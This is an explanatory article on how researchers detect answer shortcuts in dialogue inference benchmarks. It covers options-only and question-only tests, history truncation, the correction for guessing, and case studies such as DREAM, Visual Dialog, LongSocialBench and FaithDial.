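# Detecting Shortcuts in Dialogue Inference Benchmarks

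## What dialogue inference benchmarks test and what counts as a shortcut

A dialogue inference benchmark is a set of questions about things the speakers in a conversation never say outright, such as what one of them means or believes, why someone made a remark, or what will happen next. Researchers use these benchmarks mainly to compare language models, and they often give people the same questions to set a standard for the models. Each item consists of a dialogue, a question about it and the answer that counts as correct. Most benchmarks add a few wrong answers, called distractors, because a computer can mark multiple-choice questions without judgement.

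The intended inference is the reasoning step that a benchmark item was designed to require. People in conversation leave out what they expect the other person to fill in, so this step usually means combining remarks several turns apart, often with everyday knowledge. An item has a shortcut when a model can use surface cues, such as the wording of the options or one telling word in the last turn, to choose the correct answer without that step.

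### Four kinds of benchmark

Reading comprehension benchmarks for dialogue test understanding of conversations instead of passages. *DREAM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2019) was the first multiple-choice benchmark of this kind. Commonsense inference benchmarks, such as *CICERO* (Ghosal, Shen and colleagues, 2022), test inferences about the likely cause, consequence or motive of a single utterance. Theory-of-mind benchmarks, such as FANToM, test inferences about what others believe, want, know or intend. A fourth kind tests question answering over long chat histories, where the decisive remark may be many turns or several sessions back, though not every question about a real chat depends on such a distant remark.

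Sun and colleagues collected 10,197 questions on 6,444 dialogues from English exams for Chinese students aged 12 to 22, and randomly dropped surplus wrong options so that every question had three options. In one dialogue, a woman says that tomorrow is Christmas Day and a man says that his birthday is in two days. To find the date of his birthday, a reader counts two days from 24 December and gets the 26th. The wrong options are the 25th and the 27th. Two annotators classified a quarter of the development and test questions, and found that about 85% needed more than one sentence of the dialogue and 34% needed commonsense knowledge.

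For CICERO, by contrast, annotators read a dialogue and wrote a one-sentence answer to a question about one utterance in it: what caused it, what followed, what had to be true beforehand, what motivated the speaker, or how the listener felt. Roughly 80% of these answers are speculative, meaning that they are not in the dialogue and only have to be compatible with it. For example, when Linda says that she has put on weight this winter, the annotator writes that the cause was a lack of regular exercise. Ghosal and colleagues generated the distractors by running the correct answers through a language model trained to turn a sentence into one that contradicts it. Then, over 14 rounds of adversarial filtering, they replaced distractors that another model easily rejected with harder ones. Annotators checked the final options by hand.

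### A running example

Suppose Ana and Ben are talking on a Thursday. In turn 1, Ana says she will drive to the coast tomorrow, but only if Leo returns the car. They then discuss other things, including a dinner Leo is hosting next week. In turn 9, Ben says Leo is away until Sunday, and Ana answers, "Then I'd better find a book." The question is what Ana will do tomorrow.

The reader is meant to infer that the trip is off. It depends on the car, and the car depends on Leo, who is away until Sunday, so the car will not be back on Friday. Ana's "then" shows that she has drawn the same conclusion, and the book is her substitute for the trip. No single turn contains all this. Turn 1 leaves the trip open, and the local context (the turn in question and at most a few turns next to it) does not show that Ana had planned a trip. A reader needs the full history, meaning everything said up to the point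 of the question.

Here are two sets of options for the same dialogue and the same question. The correct answer is A in both.

| | Balanced options | Leaky options |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stay in with a book and miss the coast | Stay in and read a book, because she will not have the car |
| B | Stay in with a book and miss Leo's dinner | Go skiing |
| C | Take a book along to the coast | Paint the kitchen |
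| D | Take a book along to Leo's dinner | Visit a museum |

All the balanced options mention a book, and the coast and the dinner each appear twice, so counting words doesn't reveal the answer. Someone who sees only the last two turns will probably choose B, since Leo's absence seems a plausible reason to cancel a dinner. With the leaky options, the last turn is enough to pick A, because only A contains the word "book". A is also by far the longest option and the only one that gives a reason, so a test-taker might pick it without reading the dialogue.

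Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) made much the same change to a real benchmark in *DialToM*, which draws on conversations from counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, a model receives a profile of a speaker's mental state, without the dialogue, and has to pick the continuation that fits it from four options. The usual distractors, written by GPT-4o, closely resemble the true continuation. When the researchers replaced them with unrelated passages from other dialogues, accuracy rose by a reported 44 to 83 percentage points across 13 models. GPT-5's accuracy on the counselling conversations rose from 15% to 95%, with the profiles and correct answers unchanged.

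### Where the cue can sit

Cues in the answer options are the best-known shortcuts, because exam writers worried about them long before anyone tested a language model. *MedQA-MM* (2026), a study of medical questions with images, draws on the literature on exam writing to list such cues, including options of unequal length, words that echo the question, grammar that fits only some of the options, and implausible distractors. How much these cues help varies by benchmark. In *What does BERT Learn from Multiple-Choice Reading Comprehension Datasets?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested always choosing the longest option. This scored 34.3% on DREAM, one point above guessing, and about 35% on MCTest, a set of questions about short invented stories, where guessing gives 25%.

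The way the answer options relate to one another can also be a cue. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports Turner and Kurzeja's finding that rules such as picking the odd one out let a small classifier come close to the best scores on the TruthfulQA truthfulness benchmark without seeing the question. In CICERO, the correct answer may instead tend to be the option most similar to the others, because the distractors are rewritings of it. Figures from Shen, Ghosal and colleagues (2022) in *Multiview Contextual Commonsense Inference* are consistent with this. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, correct and wrong answers scored 0.68 against each other, while wrong answers scored 0.60 among themselves.

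Models that read all five CICERO options together got about 95% right, compared with 83% and 87% for two models that scored each option separately. Ghosal and colleagues surmise that joint reading gives a model more information about the task, but they do not establish what that information is. The comparison is also uneven, because the model that got 83% was the same type as the one that did the filtering, which probably put it at a disadvantage. For the successor benchmark, Shen and colleagues had people write the wrong answers and required each one to contradict something in the dialogue. The two word-overlap figures for that benchmark are almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.35.

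A question can rule out options without the text. *World Knowledge in Multiple Choice Reading Comprehension* (Liusie, Raina and Gales, 2022) gives the example "Mina's sister's name is", with David among the four choices. A question can also give away part of the reasoning. In the running example, "What will Ana do tomorrow, now that she has no car?" would supply half of the inference.

In the leaky version of that example, the strongest cue is in the local context. The end of a dialogue is a likely place for such a cue, since the latest utterances generally matter most for the reply, as Zhang and Zhao (2021) note in their survey *Advances in Multi-turn Dialogue Comprehension*. Sun and colleagues suspected something similar about DREAM and gave one of their classifiers a feature for how late in the dialogue an option's words occur. Removing the feature lowered that classifier's accuracy by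 only 0.3 percentage points.

Other cues come from the way researchers produce the dialogues. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) had language models converse from a plan in which a speaker changes a belief at a set turn, typically between turns 4 and 8, and flags the change with a stock phrase such as "Actually" or "I just realized". A filter then removed conversations in which a checking model could not detect the planned changes, which favours conspicuous changes. Six models averaged 67.5% on questions about when a belief had changed, their best result on any question type. They averaged 27.7% on questions about what the speaker had believed before the change, where guessing would score 25%. A model could do well on the "when" questions just by finding the word "Actually". Nguyen and colleagues concede that the phrases may cue models,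 but leave testing this to future work.

General knowledge is hard to classify as a shortcut because most dialogue items require some. The birthday question requires knowing the date of Christmas, and the Ana item requires knowing that a man who is away will not be dropping off a car. Such knowledge is a shortcut only when a model uses it instead of the dialogue. Liusie and colleagues found that a similar shortcut often works in tests built on written passages. They trained a model on school exam questions without the passages, then tested it on a different benchmark about everyday situations, also without the passages. It answered 54% correctly, where guessing gives 25%. The model was probably using something more general than quirks in the answer options, which would not easily carry over from one benchmark to another.

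The same cue can therefore be a shortcut in one item and a proper part of the task in another. *MedQA-MM* makes this point about clinical details. Annotators judged that about 15% of DREAM questions can be answered from a single sentence, so a reader who uses only one turn to answer one of those has done what the question requires. Researchers need to specify the intended inference before they call a cue a shortcut.

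### Chance level and the correction for guessing

Every multiple-choice score includes some lucky guesses. The chance level is the score from guessing randomly or from always giving the most common answer, whichever is higher. It is 25% for questions with four options that are correct equally often, but 70% for yes-or-no questions when 70% of the answers are "no".

To take the luck out, suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the items and guesses at the rest. Its accuracy is then *k* + (1 − *k*) × chance. Solving for *k* gives the correction for guessing:

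(accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

Si and colleagues measured an accuracy of 62.8% on DREAM for BERT, a language model then in wide use. With three options per question, the score corrected for guessing is (0.628 − 0.333) / (1 − 0.333) = 0.44. By this estimate, BERT answered 44% of the questions correctly without guessing, and lucky guesses added the other 19 points. On a test with two options, the same accuracy would give a corrected score of only 26%.

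The formula assumes that a model that does not know the answer guesses blindly among all the options. This assumption often fails, so the formula corrects for luck but not for shortcuts. For example, a model that can rule out one option in every four-option item, as with David above, and guesses among the rest will average 33%, which gives it a corrected score of 11% without any comprehension.

Scores can also fall below chance. GPT-4.1 got 6% of DialToM's counselling items right with the original, hard options, where guessing would have given 25%. Guessing would not produce so low a score over a whole test set, so something in the options must have drawn the model towards wrong answers. Yadav and colleagues hold that their hard distractors eliminate lexical shortcuts, but the low scores could equally mean that the options still contain cues that favour wrong answers. The researchers acknowledge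 that traces of GPT-4o's style may survive in the options.

### Why a high score does not show the route

On a benchmark of 100 four-option items, 60 of which have a shortcut, a model that exploits every shortcut and guesses on the other 40 items averages 70 correct answers. A model that draws the intended inference on 60 items and guesses on the rest also averages 70. Both score 60% after correcting for guessing, but only the second would keep its score if someone rewrote the options to remove the shortcuts.

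DREAM is a real example of this difficulty. In the results that Zhang and Zhao compiled, accuracy rises from 39.8% for an early neural model to 91.8% for the best one by 2021, close to the 95.5% that Sun and colleagues measured for people. Word matching alone cannot explain the 91.8%, because choosing the option that shares the most words with the dialogue yields only 42.0%, and in 54.5% of the development questions at least one distractor matches the dialogue better than the correct answer does. But this argument excludes only cues that someone has thought of and scored separately. It does not exclude a combination of weaker cues, each worth a few points.

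Finding a shortcut in a benchmark item does not show that a model used it. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake news collection, follows earlier work in defining shortcut learning as reliance on rules that succeed on the benchmark and fail when the data change. This definition describes how a model behaves, and a model may well reason its way to an answer that a cue in the item would also have given it.

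## Hiding the dialogue: question-only and options-only tests

The most direct way to check whether a benchmark requires reading its dialogues is to remove them, which researchers call a partial-input test. If a model still picks many of the correct answers, it must be relying on something other than the dialogue.

### The procedure

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, set out the usual procedure in four steps:

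1. Choose which part of each item to show, for example only the answer options.
2. Cut every item in the training set and the test set down to that part.
3. Train a new model on the reduced training set.
4. Score that model on the reduced test set.

The researcher then compares the score with chance. In an options-only test of the Ana item, a model could only guess from the balanced options, but it would find the answer in the leaky ones.

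A single correct answer could be a guess. Blind guessing on *n* four-option items scores 25% on average, with a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75 / *n*). That is 4.3 percentage points for 100 items and 1.4 for 1,000, so a score of 31% could easily be luck on 100 items but is very unlikely to be luck on 1,000. Similarly, people who check items one at a time tend to miss these cues because, as Feng and colleagues point out, the patterns only become visible over the whole dataset.

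Comparing the partial score with the score on complete items also helps. Suppose chance is 25%, and a model scores 40% from the options alone and 85% on complete items. Without the dialogue, it keeps 15 of the 60 points it scores above chance, or a quarter. The model may not use the same shortcuts when it has the dialogue, so this fraction doesn't measure how much of its full score comes from them.

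The cues a test can find depend on which parts of an item the researcher shows the model. A model that sees only the options can use differences in length and wording, or pick the odd one out. If it sees the question too, it can also use general knowledge and any hints in the question, as with Mina's sister. A high score from question and options together is therefore harder to explain, but in either case those items do not test whether the model followed the conversation.

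### Training on a part and prompting with it

Many recent studies prompt a large language model trained on general text, without training it further on the benchmark. This changes what the test can find.

A model trained on thousands of reduced items can pick up patterns left by the people or programs that wrote them. If correct answers in one benchmark tend to contain "because", the model will learn to favor answers with that word. A prompted model can't learn such patterns unless the prompt includes solved examples. It relies on general knowledge, and perhaps on patterns common to multiple-choice tests. A low score from a prompted model therefore doesn't rule out that training would uncover more patterns. A high score may also mean that the model's original training data included the benchmark or its source text.

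A third method is to train a model on complete items and hide part of the input only during testing. *None the wiser?* (Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues, 2021) used both kinds of training on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the right ending for an unfinished text from four options. HellaSwag is not about dialogue, but its items have the same form. RoBERTa and ALBERT are close relatives of BERT.

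| Accuracy on HellaSwag (chance 25%) | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on complete items | 41.1% | 81.3% | 85.4% |
| Trained and tested on endings only | 36.8% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Trained on complete items, tested on endings only | 33.1% | 65.6% | 61.4% |

ALBERT lost only nine points when it was trained and tested without the openings. It lost 24 when the openings were removed only at test time, probably because it had learned to use them and the shortened input was unlike its training data. Training on the endings alone measures how much they reveal about the answer. Removing the openings only at test time usually gives a lower score, which reflects how well one particular model performs without them.

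BERT scored low because HellaSwag had used BERT to filter out wrong endings that were too easy to reject. Testing with BERT alone would have made the benchmark look nearly free of shortcuts, even though ALBERT could answer three quarters of it without the openings. CICERO also filtered its distractors with a model, so an options-only test of CICERO needs a different kind of model from the one used in the filter.

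Prompted models tend to guess when they lack the information to answer, which makes their scores easier to compare with chance. *Correct Answers from Insufficient Histories* (Xue, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B on device logs that had been cut short. In 203 cases the visible part of the log did not determine the answer, yet the model still gave the correct one in 87 of them. It properly declined to answer only seven times.

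### The Visual Dialog dispute

The best-known argument over a partial-input test for dialogue concerns Visual Dialog, a 2017 benchmark of conversations about images. A model receives an image, the earlier questions and answers about it, and a new question, then ranks 100 candidate answers, one of which a person gave in the original conversation.

Massiceti, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue*, tried the task with neither the image nor the earlier turns. They represented each question and each answer as the average of its word vectors, lists of numbers that represent word meanings. They then used canonical correlation analysis, a statistical technique from the 1930s, to find how the question and answer vectors vary together. Learning took two seconds. To answer a new question, the method ranked the candidate answers by their correlation with it. The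 true answer ranked 16th on average, compared with 14th for the best published system and about 17th for the models in the original Visual Dialog paper. They concluded that existing systems might not be tackling the intended task at all.

In *Response to "Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue"* (2019), Das, Parikh and Batra, three of the benchmark's creators, accused Massiceti and colleagues of picking the one measure on which their method did well. The method ranked the true answer first only 17% of the time, compared with about 42% for the original models and 24% for a baseline that ignores the question and favours common answers. This weakness didn't show in the average rank because a method can improve its average rank by keeping the true answer out of the bottom half, even if it can't pick that answer out from similar ones.

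The reply also mentioned that the finding was old news, since the original Visual Dialog paper had already tested models on partial input. Das and colleagues reprinted the results:

| What the model received | True answer ranked first |
|---|---|
| Neither question, image nor history (common answers) | 23.6% |
| Question | 39.8% |
| Question and image | 42.0% |
| Question, image and history | 41.8% |
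| Question, image and history (best model listed) | 42.3% |

Das and colleagues presented these figures to defend the benchmark, but the figures damage it more than the attack did. A model given only the question achieved 87% of the best model's margin over the common-answers baseline. Adding the earlier dialogue to the question and the image did not improve results. Das and colleagues wrote that models without the image and the dialogue do only slightly worse than full models, and they accepted that the data probably contain many biases.

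Massiceti and colleagues replied in an appendix that the ranking measures were at fault, because many of the 100 candidate answers are equally good. For the question "Does she have long hair?", the true answer "No" ranked 41st, behind "No, it is short hair" and "Short". The complaint is reasonable, but Das and colleagues had already begun using a measure that addresses it, based on four people's judgements of every candidate. The simple method scored 0.35 on that measure, against 0.51 to 0.53 for models with full input, so much of its weakness was real.

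*Grounded Agreement Games* (2019) cites earlier work that found that Visual Dialog differs from single questions about images mainly in the need to work out what expressions such as "it" refer to. Many questions, such as "What colour is the bear?", contain no such expression, which may explain why the history helped so little. Researchers later asked crowd workers which questions needed the history.

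### A benchmark with rules against shortcuts

Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues (2026) designed *LongSocialBench* to avoid shortcuts, then tested whether any remained. The benchmark has 1,462 four-option items about 94 complete online discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and Reddit's r/ChangeMyView. The median discussion is about 73,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The items are about how people respond to one another: what role a comment plays, where a thread changes direction, or how one participant behaves in different parts of it. In one discussion, someone proposes crowdfunding a billboard in Cupertino to criticise an Apple redesign. The task is to identify how many of the ten direct replies endorse the idea, push back or change the subject. The answer is five, three and two, respectively.

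Twenty contributors wrote the items under rules that each targeted a particular shortcut:

- The question says only as much as it must to identify the relevant part of the thread, without exact quotes or usernames.
- Questions about a whole region of the thread need evidence from across that region, so that one striking comment cannot settle them.
- The options have parallel wording, and numerical options are close together. All four options in the billboard item have two replies changing the subject.
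- The question does not repeat distinctive phrases from the evidence, which would allow a keyword search.
- Each distractor corresponds to a plausible mistake, such as reading the wrong branch or miscounting.
- Authors search the web for distinctive phrases and rewrite or drop items whose answers turn up there.

A second contributor then answered each item from the same material the models would get, and agreed with the author on 91% of the 1,553 candidate items. A third contributor reviewed the disagreements, and 91 items that nobody could resolve were dropped.

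Liu and colleagues then prompted 18 models in five tests, which they call validity probes. The table gives average accuracy, and its last column gives the share of the models' margin over chance that remained.

| What the models received | Accuracy | Margin over chance kept |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 31.5% | 34% |
| Title and opening post only | 35.4% | 55% |
| Question only | 38.0% | 69% |
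| All comments, in shuffled order | 40.4% | 81% |
| Complete thread, question and options | 43.9% | 100% |
| Complete thread and question, no options | 7.6 points lower than with options | – |

The probes used subsets of the benchmark, but the 43.9% average covers the full benchmark, so differences of two or three points mean little.

Liu and colleagues conclude that neither the options, the question's wording nor the topic is enough to solve the benchmark. That is true, but on average the models did not come close to solving it with the thread either. They kept more than two thirds of their above-chance score in the question-only probe, and adding the whole thread raised the score by just 5.9 points.

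The average probably understates how much the thread helped the best models. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.0% with the complete thread, while the three weakest models scored below 37%, less than the question-only average. Liu and colleagues do not report probe scores for individual models, but if Claude Opus 4.7 scored near the average on the question-only probe, the thread raised its score by about 18 points.

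The question-only result is also hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues say this probe gives the models only the question. But a model that cannot see the options can only guess a letter, which would score about 25% unless the correct letters were very unevenly distributed. The score of 38.0% is hard to explain unless the models did see the options. If they did, the options alone add 6.5 points over chance, and the question adds about the same again. The title-and-opening-post result is hard to interpret for the same reason.

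One published sample item suggests how a question and its options can together give the answer away. A commenter reports that fellow owners of small software businesses find paid search advertising less and less profitable. The question is which reply offers the same kind of evidence but the opposite conclusion. One option describes the replier's own slow decline, another asks about alternatives, and a third describes twenty years of rising complexity. Only the remaining option, which describes many owners in other trades whose results have held up, reaches the opposite conclusion, so a reader can choose it without seeing the thread. Liu and colleagues picked their samples for readability rather than difficulty, so this one may be easier than most, but none of the six rules would have caught it.

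Shuffling the comments lowered the average model's score by 3.5 points, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the organisation of the discussion matters. The drop is small for a benchmark about reply chains and turning points. Most of what the average model gained from a thread evidently did not depend on the order of its comments.

Removing the options tests whether the multiple-choice format helps the models, and doing so did not change their ranking. The drop in accuracy was oddly small, however. The correction for guessing implies that a model scoring 43.9% can answer about 25% of the questions without guessing, so removing the options should have lowered its score by about 19 points, not 7.6. Perhaps the distractors had led models away from answers they could find without options. Models may also have guessed well without options, since many answers are small numbers.

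When Liu and colleagues gave models only the part of the thread that an item's author had marked as relevant, average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 55.0%. This 11-point rise measures how much accuracy the models lost by having to find that part themselves. The researchers also gave Claude Opus 4.7 labels showing how each comment counts under the item's rule. On a sample of 510 items, its accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.7% with the marked part alone, to 81.4% with the labels alone, and to 98.6% with both. Judging individual comments was therefore a larger problem for this model than finding the relevant part of the thread.

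Five graduate students who read the complete discussions averaged 72.4% on 150 items. Comparing this with the models' 43.9% overstates the gap, because the lower figure averages strong and weak models and comes from a different set of items. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 65.4% on samples with the same mix of items, using the best prompting or retrieval method for each sample. People can also score higher than 72.4%. The contributors who checked the items had the same material as the students and agreed with the authors 91% of the time, perhaps because they had completed the benchmark's training.

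### Cues that no single part contains

A high partial-input score shows that the visible part of the input gives away answers, but a low score is weaker evidence. It shows only that one model failed to find a usable pattern in that part. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this with SNLI, a benchmark in which a model decides whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. In one altered version, they added a code word to each sentence. Each code word appeared equally often with all three answers, but every pair of code words corresponded to exactly one answer. A model that saw either sentence alone could do no better than chance, while a model that saw both could score 100% using only the code words.

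The same thing can happen in a dialogue benchmark without anyone planting a code. Suppose Mia tells Ben that she will drive up on Saturday unless it snows. Two versions of the conversation, each with two questions, make four items:

| Ben's reply | Mia's last turn | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The road has gone white here." | "Actually, could you send me the train times?" | Will Mia drive? | No |
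| "The road has gone white here." | "Actually, could you send me the train times?" | Will Mia leave the car at home? | Yes |
| "It's dry and sunny here." | "Could you send me your address?" | Will Mia drive? | Yes |
| "It's dry and sunny here." | "Could you send me your address?" | Will Mia leave the car at home? | No |

The model is meant to infer snow from the white road, then connect the snow to Mia's condition for driving. Suppose a whole benchmark follows this pattern with different plans and obstacles, and speakers say "actually" whenever they drop a plan. The correct answer to each question is "yes" as often as "no", so a question-only test gives 50% accuracy. Each dialogue also has one question answered "yes" and one answered "no", so a dialogue-only test gives 50% too. A model that sees both can answer every question correctly without connecting snow to driving, by checking whether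 the dialogue contains "actually" and whether the question asks about keeping or dropping the plan.

A test that showed Mia's last turn with the question would expose this cue, but a researcher would first have to suspect that turn. Ten turns can form more than a thousand combinations, and Feng and colleagues consider it hopeless to list every possible shortcut.

Feng and colleagues also found a cue of this kind in the real SNLI. A BERT model that saw only the second sentence of each pair scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the first sentence raised this to 74.6%, so the model now solved 15% of the items it had previously got wrong. In one case, adding "camera" was enough for the model to correctly label "The young boy is crying" as contradicting the first sentence. The closest training items paired smiling at a camera with a crying child. They call the added word useless to humans, but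 they did not test this on people, who could reasonably guess that someone facing a camera is smiling. Some of the 4.5-point gain could therefore come from ordinary inference based on limited evidence.

### Chat-memory benchmarks without the history

Question-only tests seem unlikely to find shortcuts in benchmarks for long chat histories, because a model can't easily guess personal details such as the name of a stranger's dog. Results on LoCoMo, which has ten very long conversations and almost 2,000 questions, mostly support this. *Locas* (2026), which proposes a way of storing text in a model's weights, reports F1 scores for small Qwen3 models with and without the conversation. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. On questions about a single fact, the 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 37.3 with the conversation and 5.6 without it.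 On questions about time, it scored 33.5 with the conversation and 1.3 without it.

LoCoMo's "open-domain" questions are an exception. The same model scored 14.0 on them with the conversation and 10.8 without it, and a 4-billion-parameter model scored 6.7 with it and 9.5 without it. These are low scores from small models, so the models may have used the conversation poorly, but the questions could also be part of the reason. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) criticizes some LoCoMo questions for having no factual answer in the conversation, such as "What might John's financial status be?" A sensible guess at such a question may share several words with the reference answer.

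A model with no history can even have an advantage. LoCoMo includes 446 adversarial questions, and *ATANT v1.1* (2026) found that 444 of them have no reference answer, because the right response is to refuse. *The Sleeping Agent* (2026) describes a scoring rule that gives a model full marks on these questions for replying that no information is available. A program that gave this reply to every question would get about 22% of the benchmark right, so the paper leaves the adversarial questions out of its main score. In the *Locas* results, the smaller model's answers overlapped much less with the planted wrong answers when it had no conversation (5.2, against 33.0 with it), but this probably reflects missing information rather than caution.

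The same strategy scores much lower on LongMemEval, another widely used benchmark. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) reports that 30 of the 500 questions in the LongMemEval-S version call for the model to decline, so always declining scores 6%.

When answers are free text, a guess's score also depends on how it is marked. *HEAMS* (2026), a comparison of memory systems, marks LoCoMo leniently, giving a full pass for one correct entry from a list and accepting dates up to 14 days off. A no-history score means little unless the same marker and rule are used for the scores it is compared with. *ElasticMem* (2026) avoids this problem by using versions of LoCoMo and LongMemEval with ten options per question. Random guessing then scores 10% on average, but the options themselves may contain cues to the answer.

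Some newer evaluations, such as *Ground Truth First* (2026), include a no-history control. This control would not catch every shortcut in a chat history. *Convomem Benchmark* (2025) criticises LongMemEval for taking its filler conversations from other benchmarks but producing the conversations that contain the evidence separately. If the two differ in style, a model could find the relevant conversation by style alone. A no-history test cannot detect that cue, because removing the history also removes the cue.

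## Shortening the history given to a model

A truncation test removes the older turns of a dialogue but keeps the latest ones, including any cues they contain. The researcher keeps the question and options fixed, gives the model the last *k* turns, increases *k* from 0 to the full history one turn at a time, and plots the score against *k*. If the score stops rising after a turn or two, the model is probably getting its correct answers from the most recent turns, whatever inference the benchmark was meant to test.

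### Reading the curve

Suppose that a model answers an item correctly whenever it can see the turns it needs, and otherwise guesses. Let *F*(*k*) be the share of items for which the last *k* turns are enough. The model's expected score is then

*S*(*k*) = chance + (1 − chance) × *F*(*k*)

A rise in accuracy between two values of *k* therefore shows how many items depend on the turns in between. For example, suppose 60% of the items in a four-option benchmark need only the last turn and 40% need a remark ten turns back. The model scores 25% with no dialogue, 70% with one to nine turns, and 100% with ten. A researcher who stopped at five turns would wrongly conclude that the history doesn't matter.

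Real models don't always guess at random when the history is too short. In the balanced version of the Ana item, the last two turns point to a wrong option, and on such items the score can fall below chance before it rises as turns are added.

The curve also averages over items, so it can hide a small group that depends on the history. If 5% of four-option items need older turns, supplying those turns raises the score by at most 3.75 points, which is easy to miss on a test of a few hundred items.

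### Cutting at test time and cutting in training

A researcher can shorten the history only at test time, or also train a new model on shortened dialogues. As with HellaSwag, the two methods can produce very different results. Ghosal, Majumder and colleagues (2020), in *Utterance-level Dialogue Understanding*, trained a small neural network to label each utterance in a dialogue. In DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations, the label was the type of speech act, such as a question or a promise. In MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about booking services such as hotels and trains, the label was what the user wanted to do. The scores are averages of F1 over the labels. For each label, F1 combines how often the model is right when it uses the label with how many of that label's utterances it finds.

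| When the model saw earlier turns | DailyDialog speech acts | MultiWOZ user intents |
|---|---|---|
| In training and at test time | 79.5 | 96.2 |
| In training only | 61.0 | 89.6 |
| Never | 73.1 | 93.4 |

Removing the earlier turns only at test time lowered performance on DailyDialog by 18.5 points. Removing them from the training data as well reduced the drop to 6.3 points, so about two thirds of the original drop came from giving the model a kind of input it had never seen. The smaller drop is the better estimate of how much the labels depend on earlier turns, but it may still be too low, because the model could see the turns after the utterance, and a reply often reveals what came before it.

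For large language models not trained on the benchmark, shortening the history at test time alone is usually the only practical option. The mismatch between training and test inputs is probably smaller for these models, because their training data includes conversations of many lengths.

Researchers sometimes also shorten training conversations to find out how much long conversations teach a model. *TurnWise* (2026) added multi-turn conversations to a model's training, cut to at most one, two, four or eight user turns. In one set of runs, the model's score on a multi-turn chat test rose from 10.0 without the extra data to 16.9 with one turn and 20.7 with two, then stayed at about 21 with more. This shows that two-turn examples taught the model most of what longer ones did, but not that two turns of a conversation are enough to answer the test.

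A score that rises with more history doesn't prove that a model is making inferences either. Ghosal and colleagues point out that users in MultiWOZ tend to pursue the same goal until they achieve it. If the previous turns were about trains, a model can therefore label "Yes, that one please" correctly from the repeated topic alone.

### FaithDial and the CHARP probing set

One of the fullest truncation studies concerns FaithDial, a 2022 benchmark in which a model replies to a user from a short snippet of knowledge and must not add facts of its own. Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024), in *CHARP*, suspected that models could do well on FaithDial by rewording the snippet and ignoring the conversation. They varied the length of the history both when training GODEL, a small dialogue model, and when testing it. The table gives BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short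 word sequences a reply shares with a reference reply.

| History at test time | Model trained on full histories | Model trained on histories of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Last 3 turns | 15.3 | 15.1 |
| Last 2 turns | 15.1 | 15.0 |
| Last turn | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| None | 13.1 | 12.7 |

Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that the older turns are largely irrelevant to the replies. Cutting the history to the last turn lowered the score by 1.2 points, and removing that turn too lowered it by another 1.2. But the last turn is the message the model has to answer. Since the score falls so little when the model cannot see that message, it is a poor way to test whether the rest of the conversation matters.

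The model trained without history did better when tested without it (12.7) than with all of it (11.9). When the history was restored, FaithDial's automatic detector flagged 8.4% of this model's replies as containing unsupported facts, up from none. Ghaddar and colleagues suggest that the model treated the conversation as more knowledge to repeat. Training and testing were mismatched in the same way as in DailyDialog, so these results don't show that the history is harmful in itself.

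Ghaddar and colleagues built a probing set, CHARP, to measure use of the history directly. Annotators rewrote 1,080 FaithDial dialogues, each with a hard version, in which the user's last message makes sense only with the history, and an easy version, in which it makes sense alone. The snippet contains one relevant fact and one distracting fact. In one dialogue, the user mentions early on that her sister bakes for a firm in France. Several turns later, she asks where else her sister could work. According to the snippet, France has 34,000 bakeries and Germany has about 10,000, and the right reply is to suggest Germany. In the easy version, the user asks about countries "other than France".

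This design is stronger than a truncation curve because the two versions differ only in whether the model needs the older turns. The automatic scores still barely moved. For FLAN, another small model trained on FaithDial, BLEU was 22.8 on the easy version and 22.0 on the hard one. FaithDial's detector even flagged 16% of the correct replies as unsupported, compared with 0.6% of GODEL's replies to the hard version. Human raters saw a clearer difference:

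| Replies rated correct | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN, trained on FaithDial | 23% | 10% |
| GODEL, trained on FaithDial | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B, trained on FaithDial | 36% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B, prompted with three examples | 26% | 13% |
| ChatGPT, prompted with three examples | 66% | 56% |
| Mixtral, prompted with three examples | 71% | 64% |

Every model scored 7 to 13 points lower when it needed the history. But FLAN and GODEL got nearly four in five replies wrong even in the easy version. Most often they repeated the whole snippet or only its irrelevant half. In the hard version, they also more often replied that they didn't know the answer and then repeated the snippet anyway, which FaithDial's instructions to annotators encourage.

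Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that training on FaithDial makes models lose the ability to take the conversation into account. The two Llama rows don't fit this conclusion well. The trained model copied the snippet far more often than the prompted one, but it also gave twice as many correct replies to the hard version. When the prompted model failed, it mostly added outside information or invented things.

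### CHARPEval

Rating free replies by hand is slow, so the same group turned CHARP into a multiple-choice test. For *CHARPEVAL* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2025), annotators wrote five distractors for each dialogue:

- the irrelevant fact from the snippet
- a true fact that is not in the snippet
- a well-known fact about the subject of the correct reply
- a well-known fact about something else in the snippet
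- a stock phrase, such as "The best thing since sliced bread"

A model picks the reply it rates most probable out of six, so random guessing would score 16.7%. The open models had 3 to 72 billion parameters, and the best scored about 50%. Ghaddar and colleagues attribute the low scores to poor reasoning over scattered pieces of text.

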